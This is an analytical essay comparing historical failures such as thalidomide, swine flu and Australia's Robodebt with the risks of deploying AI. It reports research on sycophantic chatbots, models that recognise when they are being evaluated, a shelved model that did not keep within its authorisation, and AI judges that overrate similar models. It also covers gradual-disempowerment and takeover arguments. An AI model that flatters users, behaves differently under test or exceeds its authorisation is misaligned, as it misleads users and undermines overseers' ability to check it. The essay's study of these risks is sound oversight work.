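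In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept that people cannot rely on trial and error when a slight error could lead to catastrophe, and need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover." Morone and Woodhouse would agree. But planners may fail to recognize such difficulties in advance, as with thalidomide, which looked like the safest sleeping pill on the market.

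Planners who cannot tell whether an error will be recoverable can still limit how many people it affects by trying a product on a small group, watching that group closely and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. This works better when the harm is common. By McBride's figures, 50 women who took thalidomide during pregnancy would have had about ten severely deformed babies, when fewer than one would normally be expected. A small trial with proper records would have exposed the danger, but those families would have suffered terribly. Tests on pregnant rabbits might have spared them.

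The swine flu vaccine harmed about one person in 100,000. A first group of 10,000 people would probably have had no cases, and even a million would have had only about nine more than usual. A small trial gives false reassurance about harms this rare, so officials have to keep counting cases after the product reaches the public.

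## Which of these conditions AI deployment strengthens

An AI system can do harm through a sincere expert error even when nobody misuses it and it pursues only the goals it was given. A hospital can buy a diagnostic tool that did well in tests but misses most of the patients it was meant to find, or a ministry can let a program calculate debts by a faulty method. As with thalidomide and the tube wells, the harm then depends on how many people the mistake reaches and how soon someone stops it.

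### Different companies, similar mistakes

Hospitals and banks may all depend on the same few AI suppliers, even if each institution makes its own decisions. AI does not centralize authority the way the Chinese communes did, because no government forces these institutions to use the same model. But in October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, described dependence on a few suppliers as a vulnerability. Investment Executive's *As AI takes off regulators struggle to keep up* cites the FSB as saying that generative AI depends on a handful of suppliers of specialized hardware, cloud computing and ready-made models. In August 2026 the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20 finance ministers about the risks of the most advanced models, especially cyberattacks. FSB (2026) reports that he wanted financial institutions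 to make sure they could recover from an incident and that their critical suppliers were resilient.

Shared bad judgment is harder to notice than a supplier's breakdown. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a scoring rule shared by several firms can look best to each of them and still leave society worse off than separate, noisier judges would (recounted in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026). Competition between AI developers would remove much of this danger if their models made different mistakes.

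*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different language models make the same mistakes. It used the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often they chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
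|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies. This is unfortunate because careful institutions are likely to buy the most accurate models. Random guessing is a low baseline, though, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

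Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the figures Spiro cites, the correlation between human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If three forecasters are equally good, averaging their forecasts changes the spread of the error as follows:

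Spread of the average = spread for one forecaster × √((1 + 2 × correlation) ÷ 3)

| Correlation | Spread of the average, if one forecaster has a spread of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.77 | 0.92 |

Consulting all three models was therefore little better than consulting one. But the correlation overstates how far the models shared mistaken beliefs, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. If two people both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical however it lands, although neither has made a mistake. The models, which included GPT-4o, were also fairly old.

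Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people. He examined 179 questions open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Forecasts later moved toward the models' answers, but no more than would be expected as people learned what was going to happen. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed. Metaculus users also forecast much better than the models did, so they had little reason to copy the models.

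There is also a serious objection to the evidence that models err alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out that two models can agree often just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If all the questions were equally hard and the models erred independently, they would both be right or both wrong 58% of the time. Now suppose half the questions are easy, with each model getting 95% right, and half are hard, with each getting 45% right. Their overall accuracy is still 70% and neither influences the other, but they are now both right or both wrong 70.5% of the time.

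When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in the leaderboard data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But when they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, those models looked independent too, which revealed a problem with the correction. If all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the questions they all miss look hard, and the correction removes the shared errors it was meant to isolate. The researchers could not tell from the data whether the excess agreement came from question difficulty or from shared blind spots.

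If every available model fails on the same unusual patients, a hospital that asks a second model for a second opinion will not catch the first one's mistake that way. This is true whether the models fail because they share training data or because the cases are difficult.

But shared errors do not always leave people worse off. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some may have been unsuitable for the job. In another simulation, employers competed to fill their posts. Hired applicants got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the favored applicants had several offers to choose from. Employers did best when they all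 used the latest models, whose accuracy mattered more than their similarity.

Competition between developers protects against one company's faulty update. Hugging Face's leaderboard alone lists over 2,000 models, and an institution that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the old version for as long as it likes. But this also slows a recall, because the developer cannot replace copies that other people control. AI users are in a position closer to that of Bangladeshi families than to that of Chinese communes. They are free to choose among many developers' models, but those models may share blind spots.

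### Advisers who lean toward agreement

A chatbot can weaken dissent if a decision-maker consults it instead of a colleague who would have disagreed. This can happen without anyone being punished into silence, as Peng Dehuai was.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of 11 leading models with people's advice on the same problems. The models endorsed what the user had done or wanted to do 49% more often than humans did. They also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts chosen because forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

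They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a more candid chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In the other experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel, telling them the advice came from an AI did not measurably change its effect.

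Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, an especially sycophantic one or no chatbot, and recorded the final choice.

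The ordinary chatbot was biased toward a person's first inclination, giving 63% more arguments for it than against it. Yet people who talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer to those who had started on the other side, and they answered more accurately when there was a correct answer. The especially sycophantic chatbot neither brought people closer together nor pushed them further apart. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to make choices more extreme.

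These findings conflict less than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann compared sycophantic advice with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with candid advice. An adviser who raises too few objections is better than no adviser but worse than a candid one. President Ford heard no objections when he asked his experts about the swine flu program, so even a sycophantic chatbot might have raised a few. An official who consults a chatbot instead of a blunt colleague will probably hear fewer objections. The subject may matter too, since people are more likely to want reassurance about a family quarrel than about an investment.

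Users seem to want about as much agreement as chatbots already give them, so competition gives companies little reason to make chatbots either more flattering or more candid. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They also trusted the objective one less than an ordinary chatbot. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable.

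Warning people about flattery helps somewhat. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly logical users who become more certain of something false as a chatbot keeps confirming it. This happened much less often to users who knew the chatbot might be flattering them, but still more often than with a chatbot that made mistakes without flattering anyone. Real people may be more gullible than these simulated users, or may get bored and end the conversation.

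Replacing staff with AI can also remove dissent. Several warnings in the earlier cases came from people doing routine work. A chemist at the FDA noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations because she had to read them, and a Minnesota official called the CDC about a single paralyzed patient. In the July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak worries about governments staffed by AI systems that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign. He is concerned about abuse of power, but the same systems would also carry out an honest mistake without complaint.

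Barak would rather use AI systems as monitors than have them leak secrets when they disapprove of an order. An official cannot hide a problem from an AI by burying it in documents, and an agency could let the AI read secret files and then erase its memory of them. Such a monitor might have spotted the contradictory harvest reports of 1958 within hours, but somebody would still have had to assign it to the task and believe what it found.

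### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government stops having staff check each case. It used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, and the minister for social services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each two-week period, or fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The program often divided the yearly figure evenly across fortnights, a method called income averaging. A woman might, for example, earn 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Her yearly income of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 a fortnight, so the program would calculate that she had 1,000 dollars of unreported income in every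 fortnight she claimed benefits and that she owed money back.

Officials had compared welfare and tax records before Robodebt, but Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says the lack of human oversight was new. Without staff to check each case, the department could send far more notices. According to the legal magazine LSJ, it had gone from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016.

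The department also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how a debt had arisen and, for some periods, gave no telephone number. The department hired temporary staff who lacked the knowledge to handle the inquiries.

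Newspapers were reporting Robodebt's mistakes within weeks of its expansion. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, says that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019. Correction therefore took almost three more years after the problem was public knowledge, even though Australia had a free press, an opposition and independent courts throughout.

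The Robodebt scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government that set up the inquiry refers to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry, led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and had made many people feel like criminals. Holmes had expected to learn how such an unreliable method had become government policy, but she wrote in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

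Robodebt was probably not a sincere error, even at the start. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that income averaging would not comply with the law, but ministers were told in a proposal the next year that no new legislation was needed. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department kept using the method against other people and did not appeal, though an appeal might have produced a binding public ruling.

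How much each official knew remains in dispute. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. NACC (2026) says its investigation involved more than 40 witnesses. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion article in Independent Australia, criticizes the investigation for holding its hearings in private. It also complains that press reports of the findings all but exonerated Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015, and Kathryn Campbell, a senior public servant. Some officials may have sincerely believed that the department could use averaging on this scale. But by 2017 the department as a whole had received so many warnings that continuing looks much more like knowingly accepting harm than like a sincere error.

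Australia may be repeating part of the mistake in home care for elderly people, where the government uses an algorithm to decide how much care each person receives. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report from Tin Tức TTXVN, describes a November study of the system by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group. The study found that the algorithm often underestimated people's needs and that the assessors who visited them were not allowed to correct a wrong result. In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and review them on request. Parliament was still considering the bill in November.

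### Good test results and poor evidence

An AI tool can do well in tests for reasons unrelated to how much it helps patients. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors had already worked out. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

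Having a doctor check the machine is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people tend to trust a machine over their own evidence, which researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 breast scans, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%.

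Doctors may also lose the skill they would need to notice a mistake. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. A few months after it was introduced, they found one in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study did not assign patients at random, and the doctors may have been busier in the later period, so it does not prove that the AI caused the drop. If it did, hospitals that rely on the tool have a worse fallback than they had before they bought it.

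Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human comparison group. A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently in it, but the results can mislead even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. If its training rewarded caution on questions that resembled tests, it may be less cautious elsewhere. Barak expects testing for deliberate deception to become harder as models get better at recognizing their situation, and he recommends also monitoring models during training and use.

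A great advantage of AI over drugs and wells is that it leaves records. A company can search millions of conversations for a suspected fault, while Frances Kelsey's colleagues had to send inspectors to doctors who had kept no lists of their patients. This helps explain how OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days.

A log records what a system did, but somebody still has to find out whether it was right. The Robodebt computers held a copy of every notice, while the payslips that would have shown the mistake were in people's homes or lost. Developers also hold most of the logs, and regulators often see little. In an FSB survey of financial authorities, fewer than half of respondents collected data on firms' use of AI every year, and none did so more often. Many had trouble monitoring suppliers outside financial regulation.

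AI speeds up feedback about faults that users notice and complain about. It speeds up feedback much less when the faults look like good service or affect people other than the users. A job applicant whom a program rejects has no conversation with it to complain about, and may not know it was involved.

### Scale and what remains afterward

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to figures that Conlon and Schwardmann cite. A fault that seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each week would harm 9,000 people a week. The risk per person was similar in the swine flu program, but only about 380 people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome during the entire program.

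The number of users overstates the exposure, because most people do not ask a chatbot about their medication or their mortgage every week, and those who do may check the answer elsewhere. Scale also makes rare faults easier to find, provided that someone is counting the cases. A fault that a small trial would miss could produce thousands of cases among ChatGPT's users within a week.

A developer can withdraw a model in a day, much as Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide. But restoring the previous version does not help a couple who separated or a patient who stopped treatment because of the model's advice. Similarly, Australia cancelled or repaid most of the Robodebt money, but it could not give people back the years they spent worrying about their debts.

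AI deployment strengthens irreversibility mainly where institutions give up their alternatives to AI. A hospital that has dismissed half its radiologists cannot switch off its diagnostic software and rehire them within days. This resembles the Aral Sea more than thalidomide, because people have reorganized their work around the source of the harm. Institutions can avoid the problem at the start by keeping some staff in practice, which costs much less than training new ones later.

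### Will dangerous uses spread slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will have time to adapt. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a useful product with it, and getting people to change how they work. Only the last has large effects on society, and they expect it to take decades. Factories had electric motors for nearly 40 years before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

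In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work, they examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took over twenty years to develop because engineers could not safely put many on the road until they had learned from a few. Regulation, such as the American FDA's supervision of medical devices, adds further limits.

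Popular tools can have less influence than their user numbers suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but the distinction between having a tool and depending on it is still useful.

Their argument is the best reason to doubt that AI errors will resemble the worst historical cases, but it is less convincing as a prediction about every government office. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and it still went from a pilot to 20,000 notices a week in about a year and a half. Old and simple methods can be dangerous too, and they spread fast if a ministry expects to save money and no regulator has to approve them first. Legal limits can also be delayed. The European Union's AI Act classes software that grants or reclaims welfare benefits as high-risk, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the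 main duties for such systems until December 2027.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, came out a few months before the essay but offers a deeper reply to it, arguing that slow change can be dangerous in itself. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, each step may look sensible, but institutions will have less need to respond when people object. A firm or country that holds back may lose out to one that doesn't. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and there may never be a single disaster that makes everyone stop.

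If this is right, the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor count on would help little, because people would be losing the means of correction during them. The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, which is far from certain. Voters may also resist more than the argument assumes. Barak doubts that a democracy could tolerate AI that impoverished most of its citizens, since unease about AI already unites American voters of both parties. But his view depends on elections continuing to work, which *Gradual Disempowerment* questions.

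### Who can stop a release today?

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. OpenAI gave the evidence for caution more weight than it had with the GPT-4o update, in effect requiring those who wanted to launch to show that the model was ready.

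But no law required this. OpenAI designed the tests, judged the results and bore the cost of the delay. Its decision was more like the Soviet leadership's choice, for its own reasons, to cancel the Siberian canal than like Kelsey's refusal.

Outside evaluators could make such decisions easier to trust. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. This would give outsiders the separate source of information that Kelsey had to fight for. The arrangement is still voluntary, and the evaluators can only persuade managers or alert the public unless the companies also give them a veto. Russell Alexander could do both in 1976, but he did not stop the swine flu program.

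Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, test the models itself, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, so they carry part of the burden of proof, but they do not need the Commission's approval before launching a model.

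| Check | Voluntary? | Who can stop a release | Who must produce evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American drug approval since 1962 | No | The FDA, before sale | The company | The drug stays off the market |
| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | OpenAI | Whoever OpenAI decides | OpenAI chooses |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Yes | The company | Mostly the evaluators | The company can launch |
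| EU powers over general-purpose models | No | The Commission, usually after launch | The company in part, and the Commission to justify an order | The model stays on sale |

Illinois will add compulsory audits in 2028, but an audit usually examines what a company has already done, so it is closer to a factory inspection than to drug approval. Its value will depend on what happens when an auditor finds something wrong.

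Most AI products, then, are released unless somebody finds a reason to stop them, as in West Germany in 1957. This is sensible for a tool that drafts emails, where faults are easy to correct and a long review would mainly delay something useful. It is harder to defend for software that decides who gets medical treatment or owes the state money. An inexpensive test on a few thousand past cases would have exposed the flaw in income averaging before the first letter went out.

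More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes, as the arithmetic of two approvals showed. Developers increasingly use one AI model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. A company that replaces its human testers with an AI judge may therefore get higher scores even though its check is weaker.

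### How far historical analogy carries

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, lists thirteen ways a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might cause a catastrophe and matches each with past events. For example, Cortés and Pizarro overthrew empires with a few hundred men, and the British East India Company began as a trading firm and came to govern much of India. The essay argues that a superintelligence with narrow goals and better planning could likewise end up in control.

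Such examples fairly answer the claim that the danger is pure fantasy. They cannot show how likely it is, because the essay deliberately collects precedents in which a similar pattern did serious harm. Studying only the disasters among a thousand government programs has the same flaw. Pánfilo de Narváez also led a few hundred Spaniards into unfamiliar country, in Florida in 1528, but only four of them survived. The essay's author acknowledges extensive help from an AI system. If that system behaved like the chatbot Conlon and Schwardmann tested, it would have suggested examples that supported the thesis more readily than examples that did not.

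An analogy holds only if the conditions that mattered in the first case are also present in the second. Comparing Pizarro with a superintelligence depends on a machine having its own aims and a large advantage over everyone else, and nobody has seen such a machine take over a country. To compare Robodebt with a hospital's faulty software, we need only suppose that managers trust reassuring figures, staff defer to the computer and injured people struggle to be heard. All of this has happened many times, some of it without computers.

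The old cases are a poor guide to how quickly AI failures will be noticed or how large they will be. The time needed to notice a drug's harm depended on how long the harm took to appear in patients and how long reports took to arrive by mail, while an AI fault can come to light over a weekend or stay hidden in decisions that nobody reviews. None of the old cases involved a product that helped to evaluate itself, but officials can now ask a chatbot to summarize the evidence on chatbots, and developers already use models to test and monitor other models.
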